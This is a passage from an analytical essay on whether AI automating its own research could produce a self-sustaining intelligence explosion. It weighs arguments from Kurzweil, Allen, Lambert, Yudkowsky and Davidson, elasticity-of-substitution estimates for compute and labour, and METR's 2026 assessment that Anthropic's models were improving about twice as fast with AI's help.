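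So observer selection does not seriously weaken the evidence from hominid brains, though evolution may still have been enormously lucky at some earlier stage. That stage might not be hard for engineers. Evolution has produced a freely rotating wheel only a handful of times, because natural selection does not favor intermediate forms that are useless on their own, but people make wheels easily. Steps that were easy for evolution could also be hard for engineers, and Yudkowsky allows that the difficulty curve for engineering may have a different shape from the one for evolution. Steady progress by natural selection is therefore only indirect evidence about AI research.

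### The complexity brake

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued that intelligence gets harder to understand as scientists learn more about it. They were answering Kurzweil, who had predicted in 2001 that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) reprints his prediction.

Human-level AI requires software as well as fast hardware, according to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*. To get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or build something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain in detail by 2045, Kurzweil's date, would require science to accelerate massively. Allen and Greaves instead expected a "complexity brake", in which deeper study of natural systems demands ever more specialised knowledge and ever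 more complicated theories (quoted in Kling, *The Complexity Brake*). They supposed that a singularity "might one day occur", but only a very long time from now (extracts in *Existential risk from AI*).

In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen appeared not to have read his 2005 book and had addressed none of its arguments. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the real disagreement is about how fast the relevant understanding grows. Kurzweil believed that it was growing exponentially and would produce software as intelligent as humans by the time the hardware was ready.

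Since then, AI developers have made most of their progress by the third route, building systems from scratch without a detailed theory of the brain, so the brake on neuroscience slowed AI much less than Allen and Greaves expected. Their general point still holds, because AI systems and the organisations that build them have also become more complicated. Applied to AI research itself, the brake resembles the fishing-out effect, with the added difficulty of coordinating specialists. Like Chollet's argument, it doesn't account for how much extra research each advance provides.

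### Lossy self-improvement

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that language models are becoming central to their own development, and he expects rapid progress in 2026. But his definition of recursive self-improvement also requires each model to bring a bigger improvement than the last and the loop to lose no efficiency as it runs. He expects friction to prevent these conditions from being met, so that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

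Some of the friction comes from the work itself. AI agents can already adjust a model to lower a single error score, but a lower score doesn't necessarily make the model more useful, let alone better at designing its successor. Lambert says that over 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without making the model worse at other things. He thinks the best researchers are those who can make many ideas work together. He also says that "AutoML", software that searched for better model designs, caused excitement during his doctorate but never changed his job.

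Running many agents at once adds more friction. A researcher can make good use of three or four, and some people can manage 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Agents built on similar models also tend to try similar solutions. Lambert illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, the computer design rule behind Thorstad's example of a program that can become at most ten times faster. If a tenth of a project must happen in sequence, as in that example, ten agents make it 5.3 times as fast, and a hundred make it only 9.2 times as fast.

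Finally, companies have to decide who gets scarce computing. Finding the improvements AI makes today costs less than a million dollars a day, and Lambert doubts that managers will give AI systems billions of dollars' worth of computing to run experiments from start to finish. This restraint is a policy choice, and competition between companies could weaken it.

Growth stays exponential if friction wastes a constant share of each gain. If each generation would have improved on the last by 20 per cent and friction wastes three-tenths of that gain, growth continues at 14 per cent per generation. Lambert's argument for linear growth therefore requires the wasted share to rise as AI improves, and he does claim that losses rise with the number of agents. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky describes a chess match in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who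 coordinated their moves online. Yudkowsky uses the match to show how badly human minds combine, but it also gives Lambert's claim some support, because agents that think alike might combine badly too.

Agents can improve in quality as well as grow in number. Yudkowsky expects faster or larger minds to be worth more than extra ones, and better-designed minds to be worth most of all. A better researcher might shorten the sequential tenth of the project, which would raise the limit in Amdahl's law. Lambert's case is therefore strongest against a laboratory that adds copies of the same model, and weaker against one whose models become better at choosing what to try. He doubts that models will improve in this way quickly, because he thinks research has too many goals at once for a model to optimise, but he supports this with experience rather than measurements.

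### Who has to prove what

Thorstad stresses that the singularity hypothesis is ambitious, since it predicts a break in history after which humanity's fate depends largely on its dealings with artificial agents. Its eminent defenders include Good, Solomonoff, Chalmers and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but their support is no substitute for evidence that growth would last. Even mild diminishing returns compound over many cycles, so an advocate of prolonged acceleration has to give reasons to think returns would stay high throughout.

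Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that skeptics of an intelligence explosion also have something to explain. Human engineers kept computing improving exponentially for decades. For faster engineers to make no difference, chips would have to suddenly become harder to improve just as AI took over their design, and nothing in the record suggests that would happen. Evolution also shows no sign of a barrier just above the human level. He added that negating any argument for an intelligence explosion produces an argument against one, so weaknesses in one side's case don't prove the other's.

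This is a fair answer to anyone who predicts no speed-up at all. It does not meet the burden of proof that Thorstad's objection creates, because Yudkowsky grants that difficulty might rise at some later point and expects only that AI would make whatever improvements were available before then. Chalmers' defence, that proportionate gains need to last for only a limited number of rounds, reduces this burden, but most of it remains because evidence that the first few rounds would go well is not evidence about the hundredth.

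### When the improver changes

Extrapolating from similar cases often works better than reasoning from the details. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by recalling when they finished last year than by planning the trip in their heads. But this year's shopping closely resembles last year's, and Yudkowsky shows that people disagree about which past cases AI resembles. Kurzweil chose Moore's law. The economist Robin Hanson chose the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and inferred that the next such transition would shorten the economy's doubling time to between a week and a month. A participant in an online discussion chose past beliefs that a new world was coming, none of which has come true.

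Yudkowsky compares the problem to one that Robert Lucas identified in economics. While the US Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation, economists observed that unemployment fell when inflation rose. When the Fed stopped trying, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the relationship changed. Similarly, a trend recorded with human researchers may not continue once AIs replace them. Lucas's point does not determine which way the trend will move. Yudkowsky expects it to rise because AIs doing research could improve their own minds, while Lambert expects increasing losses.

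Historical cases can still rule out sweeping claims. The growth of the world economy shows that bottlenecks don't always prevent exponential growth. Human evolution shows that not every step up in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware, and the history of science shows that a process can improve its own tools for centuries without explosive growth. But these cases don't show how strong the feedback in automated AI research is.

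When the physicist Enrico Fermi started the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction in Chicago in 1942, he knew how many new neutrons each neutron in his pile of uranium produced. The average was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It would have been much faster if a small share of the neutrons had not emerged late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi could raise the output safely because he knew about this delay and had calculated in advance when the reaction would sustain itself. He could not have learned either from the output of a weaker pile, which levelled off each time he adjusted it.

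## Whether experiments and training runs hold back automated research

Most estimates of r count only researchers, but AI research also needs computers. Researchers can seldom predict whether a new training method will help, so they test it by training a model. Automation could give a company a million extra researchers but no extra chips for testing their ideas. The new researchers would also compete with the experiments for hardware, because they are programs that run on the same kind of chips. Sceptics of a software-only feedback loop argue that, past a certain point, more ideas would only add to the backlog of experiments waiting to run.

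Experiments already take most of the computing used in research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, while the final training of released models used 10 per cent. A company that devotes this much of its computing to experiments evidently finds them valuable, but we can't infer from this how much it could achieve with far more researchers and the same machines.

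### Substitutes and complements

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply a standard formula to research effort F:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is the computing available for experiments, L is research labour (human or artificial), and γ is the weight on computing. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements and the scarcer one limits output, just as a bakery with one oven can bake only so much bread however many bakers it hires. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of computing.

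Suppose computing stays at 1, the two weights are equal, and automation raises labour from 1 to 1,000. If σ is 0.5, effort rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.0005), or about 2. If σ is 2, it rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × √1,000)², or about 266. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas function. With a weight of two thirds on computing, a thousandfold increase in labour then multiplies effort by the cube root of 1,000, which is 10.

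| σ | Weight on computing | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 1/2 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 1/2 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 10 | No limit |
| 1 | 1/2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 1/2 | 266 | No limit |

A thousandfold increase in labour raises effort tenfold both when σ is 0.83 with equal weights and when σ is 1 with two thirds of the weight on computing. Effort has a ceiling in the first case but not in the second, so early results from automated research might not show whether a ceiling exists.

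The value of σ also changes the condition for self-sustaining acceleration on fixed hardware. In terms of r, Whitfill and Wu's conditions are:

- If σ is above 1, r must be above 1, as in the models without experiments.
- If σ is 1, r multiplied by labour's weight must be above 1. With a weight of one third on labour, r must be above 3.
- If σ is below 1, ideas must get easier to find as technology improves. Whitfill and Wu think this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without any help from AI.

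These conditions describe the long run. A σ of 0.83 rules out endless acceleration, but research effort could still grow up to 32-fold before reaching the ceiling.

### What laboratories bought as prices changed

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of four AI laboratories: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When wages rise relative to the price of computing, a laboratory has a reason to use more computing per employee, and the more easily computing can replace employees, the larger the increase. If relative wages double, a fourfold rise in computing per employee implies a σ of 2, while a rise of only 41 per cent implies a σ of 0.5.

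They assembled 27 yearly observations from between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers came from a business database, pay from financial statements and job advertisements, and computing prices from the rental rates of the chips each laboratory probably used. They had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. These data gave a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which makes labour and computing strong substitutes.

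Whitfill and Wu then tried a different measure of the computing input. Results from a small model may not carry over well to a large one, so progress may depend on the number of experiments close in size to the biggest training runs. They calculated this number by dividing research compute by training compute and multiplying by x, a factor for how well researchers extrapolate from smaller tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, x is 1,000. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The formula doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

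Both versions use the same purchases, and in both, laboratories moved spending from wages to computing, but the versions measure price differently. One uses the price of computing, which fell sharply relative to wages. Laboratories spent a growing share of their budgets on computing as it got cheaper, which means they were substituting it for labor. The other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because training runs grew so fast. Since laboratories spent a growing share on experiments even as they became more expensive, they apparently found no good replacement for them.

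Whitfill and Wu leave open which version is right. The raw-computing version has better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the calculation should not have changed the result, and the result changed completely. They also warn that four companies are a small sample, that much of the pay data is guesswork, and that a common cause, such as researchers becoming more productive, could have raised both wages and the use of computing.

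The finding of strong substitution is also less stable than Whitfill and Wu's summary of their checks suggests. σ falls to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) when only data from 2020 onwards are used, and to 0.89, below the threshold, when computing prices are calculated differently. In the near-frontier version, σ never exceeds 0.13. But that version relies more heavily on the assumed one-third ratio, which makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same every year unless x changes. The estimate that OpenAI's experiments took 90 per cent of its research and development computing suggests a very different ratio. Using the wrong ratio would not distort the estimate of σ if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

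Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive and propose more direct tests. A laboratory could give its teams random amounts of labour and computing and compare their progress. That would be expensive, so the laboratory could vary AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest test would be to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with both.

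### Counting computers as an input

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used spending to estimate the share of research effort that comes from computing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that their central estimates of r, before any correction for experiments, range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three fields of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if r stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else held research back.

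Ho and Whitfill base their correction on how a company divides its budget. If it spends sensibly, the last dollar for computing brings as much progress as the last dollar for staff, and each input's share of spending equals its weight in the Cobb-Douglas function. OpenAI's 2024 budget included about 1 billion dollars for research computing and 700 million for salaries, so computing's share was 59 per cent. Adjusting for non-research staff, pay in stock and a broader definition of research raises this to about 75 per cent, so they settled on roughly two thirds. If computing stays fixed, only labour, which has the remaining third of the weight, can grow. The effective value of r then falls to a third of what it was, to between 0.4 and 0.6, and progress slows down.

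The rough estimate of r = 1.3 from growth at AI laboratories also shrinks. It included only staff growth, but OpenAI's computing grew 3.7-fold a year, and if that growth counts as research effort too, r falls to just under 1. If computing is then held fixed, r falls to a third of that, about 0.3. Davidson and Houlden made a much smaller correction, lowering r only from 4 to 3 for the case where computing for experiments stops growing.

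The threefold cut assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing, is exactly 1. If the two are substitutes, labour's weight would grow as AI researchers multiplied and the cut would be smaller, whereas if they are complements the cut would be larger. One year's spending shares are not enough to tell which case holds, because they reflect a single mix of labour and computing.

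Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds self-sustaining acceleration in 49 per cent of simulations. The model counts only the computing that runs AI researchers and expressly leaves out bottlenecks from experiments and training. For acceleration to occur in this model, AI must both take over more research tasks and do them with less computing. The returns on reducing computing are more likely to be the constraint, and Tadepalli's central estimate for them is 1.07. If experiments lowered these returns by even a tenth, they would fall below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

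Ho and Whitfill doubt that more analysis of old data will settle the matter, and would prefer experiments. One experiment would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and record how many improvements they find. Another would test whether algorithms that do well in small training runs keep their advantage in large ones. They also want to know how much progress comes from better data, which Patel and Han have since studied in small models. The tests of scale are the hardest to arrange because very few organisations have enough computing for a frontier training run, which is what checking a result at full size requires.

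### Smaller and cheaper experiments

Sceptics at Epoch AI use an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.7, taken from US manufacturing. If labour and compute have equal weights, that would limit AI software progress to about six times its present speed. Tom Davidson disputes the comparison in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The manufacturing estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to machines varied about twofold, whereas automation could change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, while AI researchers might become cleverer and faster as well as more numerous. The median guess of eight AI researchers in a survey he cites was that progress would be six times as fast if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one.

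The ceiling on progress also depends on which input is scarce at the start. For a laboratory with thousands of chips and a single researcher, the formula with equal weights and a σ of 0.5 implies that adding researchers could never more than double progress, which is absurd. The weights have to reflect the initial scarcity, so a ceiling calculated with arbitrary weights is a poor guide to a real laboratory.

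Davidson thinks a maximum speed-up of less than tenfold is implausible because abundant researchers could get more from a fixed stock of chips. They could test ideas on smaller models, design more informative experiments and stop unpromising ones early. They could also rewrite their code so that each experiment runs faster. A washing-machine factory has few comparable opportunities. Some improvements, such as better prompts or better tools for a finished model, may need hardly any large experiments.

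Better algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs, so the number of experiments can grow even if the hardware stays fixed. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many tests of models at a given level of capability.

The counter-argument is that better algorithms also make the largest training runs more effective. If efficiency doubles for both the tests and the final run, a test using a given amount of hardware is still the same fraction of the final run, so the number of near-frontier experiments does not change. This matters because small tests are not always a reliable guide. Some findings show up only at scale, such as the benefit of dividing compute between model size and training data as the Chinchilla researchers advised.

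Davidson replies that experiments near the size of the largest training runs cannot have been essential. Over the past decade, the largest runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so researchers could run fewer of these experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. This is a good objection to the idea that such experiments set a hard limit on progress, but it assumes that gains in measured efficiency reflect new discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues showed that using the same few inventions in larger runs also raises measured efficiency, so discovery might have slowed without anyone noticing.

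Another possibility is that researchers learned to extrapolate from smaller tests. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, this would mean that x rose. If automated researchers could keep raising x, they could run more useful experiments on the same hardware. Whether computing holds back automated research would then depend on how well people or AI systems can predict the results of large runs from small ones. Chan and colleagues note that some extrapolations from very small scales already work and that further research could plausibly improve them. But they call the evidence on computing bottlenecks mixed, because small tests may become less informative as the largest runs grow.

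Davidson's analysis for Forethought concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. He expects the exact value to matter little at first but a great deal later. With equal weights, a thousandfold increase in labour multiplies effort by 10 at the bottom of this range and by 32 at the top, already a sizeable gap. A hundred-thousandfold increase multiplies it by 20 at the bottom and 316 at the top. He tentatively estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could rise by five orders of magnitude in under a year without new hardware.

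### Algorithms that wait for compute

Even if automated researchers found better algorithms without large experiments, the algorithms might need large training runs to be of any use. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model of capability:

C = min(A, T) · T

C is AI capability, A is algorithm quality, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. While A is below T, capability is A × T, the usual effective compute. Once A exceeds T, capability is T², and better algorithms no longer raise it.

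Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. The company can't use the better algorithms until it has more computing. If T then doubles to 200, capability quadruples to 40,000, and if T reaches 1,000, capability reaches a million.

This would stop a feedback loop on fixed chips, because better algorithms would no longer produce better researchers. If hardware kept growing, however, each doubling of training compute would quadruple capability as long as good algorithms were available, so exponential growth in computing would sustain even faster exponential growth in capability.

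The extreme version is too pessimistic about small training runs, where algorithms are still improving, though more slowly than at the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates, as Cunningham and colleagues report them, put algorithmic progress at about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at frontier scale.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that the bias towards large runs may result from what researchers were looking for. In principle, researchers could already know how to build a superintelligent system but lack the computing to run it. The paper suggests that this hasn't happened because they have little reason to look for algorithms that no available computer can run, and no way to check that they work. If computing stopped growing for a long time, the incentive would change, and people or AI systems might look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic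 laboratories already do to some extent.

Economists call this directed technical change. If the explanation is right, a determined effort could achieve more at small scale than past progress suggests, and a fast feedback loop on fixed chips remains possible. But the historical record is not enough to confirm this explanation, because frontier laboratories have never had to work for years with the same amount of computing.

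### Retraining as a delay

Time is a separate constraint. Jones's equation sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it predicts that enough researchers could make almost any amount of progress in five minutes. In practice, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The longest wait is often for training a new model, which can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues.

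Davidson examined this delay in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He assumed that automated research would already be accelerating, with the pace of software progress doubling after every five doublings of software. To double the pace of the whole cycle, a company must also halve its training time. It can do so by using one doubling of training efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the compute, rather than a better model. The pace of the cycle therefore doubles after six doublings of software instead of five.

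Retraining has a small effect on the timetable unless acceleration is extreme. If the pace of progress doubles every five doublings of software, the whole infinite series of doublings takes 7.7 times as long as the first. If retraining means the pace doubles every six instead, the series takes 9.2 times as long as the first, an increase of about 20 per cent. When the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of software, slowing that to every two lengthens the total by about 70 per cent.

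Davidson also built a simple simulation, which gave much longer delays. It starts with an AI system that can do all AI research and was trained in a single 100-day run. Software progress is already about ten times as fast as in 2025. The company then splits the computing power used for that run equally between finding better algorithms and continually retraining the AI. The table gives the number of months until software becomes infinite in the equations, which stands in for whatever real limit would come first.

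| Doublings of software needed to double its pace | No retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

If full automation arrives suddenly, retraining makes the process two to three and a half times as long, because training runs are still long at that point. The 20 per cent figure assumes that companies shorten their runs gradually as research speeds up, so that training is already quick by the time AI fully automates research.

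Retraining does not turn acceleration into a slowdown in either analysis. But both assume that training can keep getting shorter, which requires a company to keep all its chips busy on shorter and shorter runs. If some training steps must happen in sequence, each generation would take at least as long as those steps. Companies could partly avoid the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training, but Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far this can go.

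## How strong the feedback is in 2026

Diminishing returns, scarce experiments and slow training runs each weaken the feedback by an uncertain amount. Researchers made two serious attempts in 2026 to measure the remaining feedback. In September, Cunningham and colleagues calculated from published data that it was too weak to sustain itself. Their result is compatible with METR's report in November, from inside Anthropic, that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

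### One lap of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues follow an improvement once round the loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort improves the algorithms again. Each step has an elasticity, the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1 per cent. With staff and hardware fixed, progress accelerates if the product of the three is above 1:

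returns to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The first term is r, which the economists estimate as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. They assume efficiency triples each year. Growth in effort is an average of the growth in staff, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI assistants, weighted by what laboratories spend on each. Staff numbers have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold. Laboratories don't publish the growth in compute for AI assistants, so the economists assume that effort as a whole also triples each year, which makes r equal to 1.

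They use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for the last term. Doubling a model's training compute adds about 4.5 points to its ECI score, or about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount.

The middle term, x, is the proportional gain in research effort from one more ECI point. The condition becomes 1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x must be above about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from the older model to the newer one made its research 15 per cent more productive. At that rate, the 4.5 points gained from doubling efficiency would roughly double research effort, which is just enough to keep the pace from falling when r is 1.

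The economists say they have almost no evidence on x. Their rough estimate starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its coding agent in February 2025. At that time, studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In 2026, Anthropic staff who had used another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, said it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which gives the whole loop a strength of 0.56. A strength of 1 would have required about a tenfold gain over those 16 points.

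### How firm the result is

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It is self-reported and describes people's own tasks, whereas research also needs computers. If labour has a third of the weight in research effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimated from OpenAI's budget, a fourfold gain in labour raises effort by only about 60 per cent.

Another way to estimate x is from spending. The economists treat a better model as more copies of the old one, and older estimates imply that each ECI point is worth 15 to 30 per cent more copies. If AI assistants account for a tenth of the research budget, which is a guess, each point adds only 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort. On this estimate, the loop could not reach a strength of 1 until AI assistants accounted for at least half the budget.

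| Basis for the estimate | Gain in effort per ECI point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 15% | 1 |
| Fourfold gain reported at Anthropic, at face value | 9% | 0.56 |
| Gains of 1.4 to 2 times in METR's survey of technical workers | 2–4% | 0.14–0.28 |
| Fourfold gain, with labour a third of research effort | 3% | 0.19 |
| Spending, with a tenth of the budget on AI assistants | 1.5–3% | 0.1–0.2 |

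All these rows set r to 1. Ho's best guess is that efficiency across all stages of training grows tenfold a year. If research effort still triples each year, r is 2.1 and the first estimate gives a strength of about 1.2, above the threshold. But combined with four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute, tenfold efficiency gains should have added about 25 ECI points a year, while Epoch AI observed only 14 or 15. Reducing the value of each doubling to match the observed scores brings the strength back down to about 0.7. The economists' own assumptions fit the observed scores better, predicting 16 to 18 points a year.

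An error in the other direction, which would make the estimate of r too high, is also likely. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding assistants had grown a hundredfold in six months. If such assistants make up a tenth of research spending and their use grew a hundredfold in a year, total effort grew more than fourfold, and r falls to about 0.76 unless efficiency gains also sped up.

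On the data available in September, the feedback loop was probably below the threshold, and a strength of 0.56 is nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle. In a note for METR, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say it is meant as a first draft. They also say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration, because none of the evidence for bottlenecks is overwhelming.

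Their main reason for caution is that x seems to be rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, after which models still could not help with research at all. An average over 16 points can therefore be much lower than the value for the latest few. If x had climbed steadily from zero, for instance, an average of 9 per cent would mean a current value of about 18 per cent, which is above the threshold.

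### Where an acceleration could stall

Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts that would pass this test only at first. Suppose training has two necessary steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. At first, a 1 per cent improvement in that step raises overall efficiency by 0.5 per cent. After the step has become ten times as efficient, a further 1 per cent adds only 0.09 per cent, so the feedback loop weakens. Some steps also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's rated speed can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

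The economists expect AI to help most where a computer can easily check the result, such as when an agent makes a finished model run faster. New model designs take much longer to test. The economists suggest that laboratories record which kinds of algorithm improve most with AI's help, because a burst of progress limited to the easily checked kind would probably be short-lived.

A second possibility is that only narrow capabilities accelerate. The loop requires AI that is good at improving algorithms, but not AI that is good at running a business or treating patients, and data for such work may stay scarce while optimisation advances quickly. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. They imagine AI solving old puzzles in mathematics and discovering new materials by computation while progress in messier fields stays slow. Narrow progress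 could still spread to other fields if, for example, an optimising system found a way for models to keep learning after release.

### What the laboratories say about themselves

Most published figures on AI's part in AI research come from companies that sell AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. It also compares Claude's decisions with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in this comparison, Claude models from 2025 chose better than people half the time, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time.

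Anthropic later estimated, using its own models as raters, that the share of its AI research led by Claude rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Benjamin Todd, a forecaster, extended the trend and concluded that Claude would lead most of the research by mid-2027 and might come close to full automation by the end of that year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his extrapolation. But the share of research Claude leads is a poor measure of how much it contributes to progress. If Claude first takes over the quarter of projects that are easiest to specify and check, the remaining projects may limit overall progress.

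OpenAI's hundredfold rise was in the share of its research compute that coding assistants use. A share can't exceed 100 per cent, so this one must have started at 1 per cent or less, and it can't keep growing at that rate. The rise shows that OpenAI's managers thought the assistants worth far more of the company's scarce compute than before, but it doesn't measure what the company got in return.

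### Agents and the low branches

A public contest outside the laboratories gives a clearer view of what agents contribute. Entrants race to train a small language model to a set prediction error. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. One human entry, a new training method called Muon, cut the time by 21 per cent on its own, and developers have since used it in models thousands of times larger. Two recent records set with AI help made smaller gains. One saved about 1.2 per cent by replacing slow loops in the code with faster library calls, and the other saved 0.9 per cent by combining two chip operations.

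Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare such agents to apple pickers who strip the low branches quickly and cheaply but can't reach the rest. One agent may do as much as one person, but two agents do less than two people because both can reach only the same low branches. In March 2026, on a loose reading of the evidence, they estimated that agents could advance a well-studied problem by about a month of professional work before stalling.

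METR tested this idea on the same contest. People who had worked on it estimated that human labour cost roughly 2,500 dollars for each 1 per cent gain in speed. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agent was cheaper at first, but its progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. The agent's result comes from a single run. In other tests, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but often fail at complicated debugging. Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra let language models attempt four research projects on their own and found weaknesses in the models' judgement and execution.

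The apple-picking model is strong evidence against relying on the number of agents alone. Cunningham and colleagues describe a second feedback loop, in which AI makes AI cheaper to run, so a laboratory can afford more of it. In principle, this loop could make acceleration self-sustaining even when the main loop is too weak to do so by itself. But it contributes very little if the extra agents find nothing new.

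The main feedback loop still holds, because it depends on each new model being able to make discoveries that the last one couldn't. Cunningham and Shetty themselves expect a burst of discoveries after every major release. The bursts may blend into a smooth curve, since releases are frequent and each human discovery leads to more that agents can make. How much further each model can get is again the question of x, which can't be estimated for AI research in general from a contest that people have already worked on for two years.

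### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best measurement so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to the scores of unreleased models, data on training compute and about fifteen interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the speedup could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

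The public evidence is the 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the estimate was 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Infobae reports that METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison.

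METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster.

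People still ran the research. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. METR saw no convincing sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within a year, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment.

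Anthropic set itself an early-warning threshold, met when AI plausibly makes progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much. In August, its public report said that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the company's research (full statement in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic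 Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

### How much faster the researchers must be working

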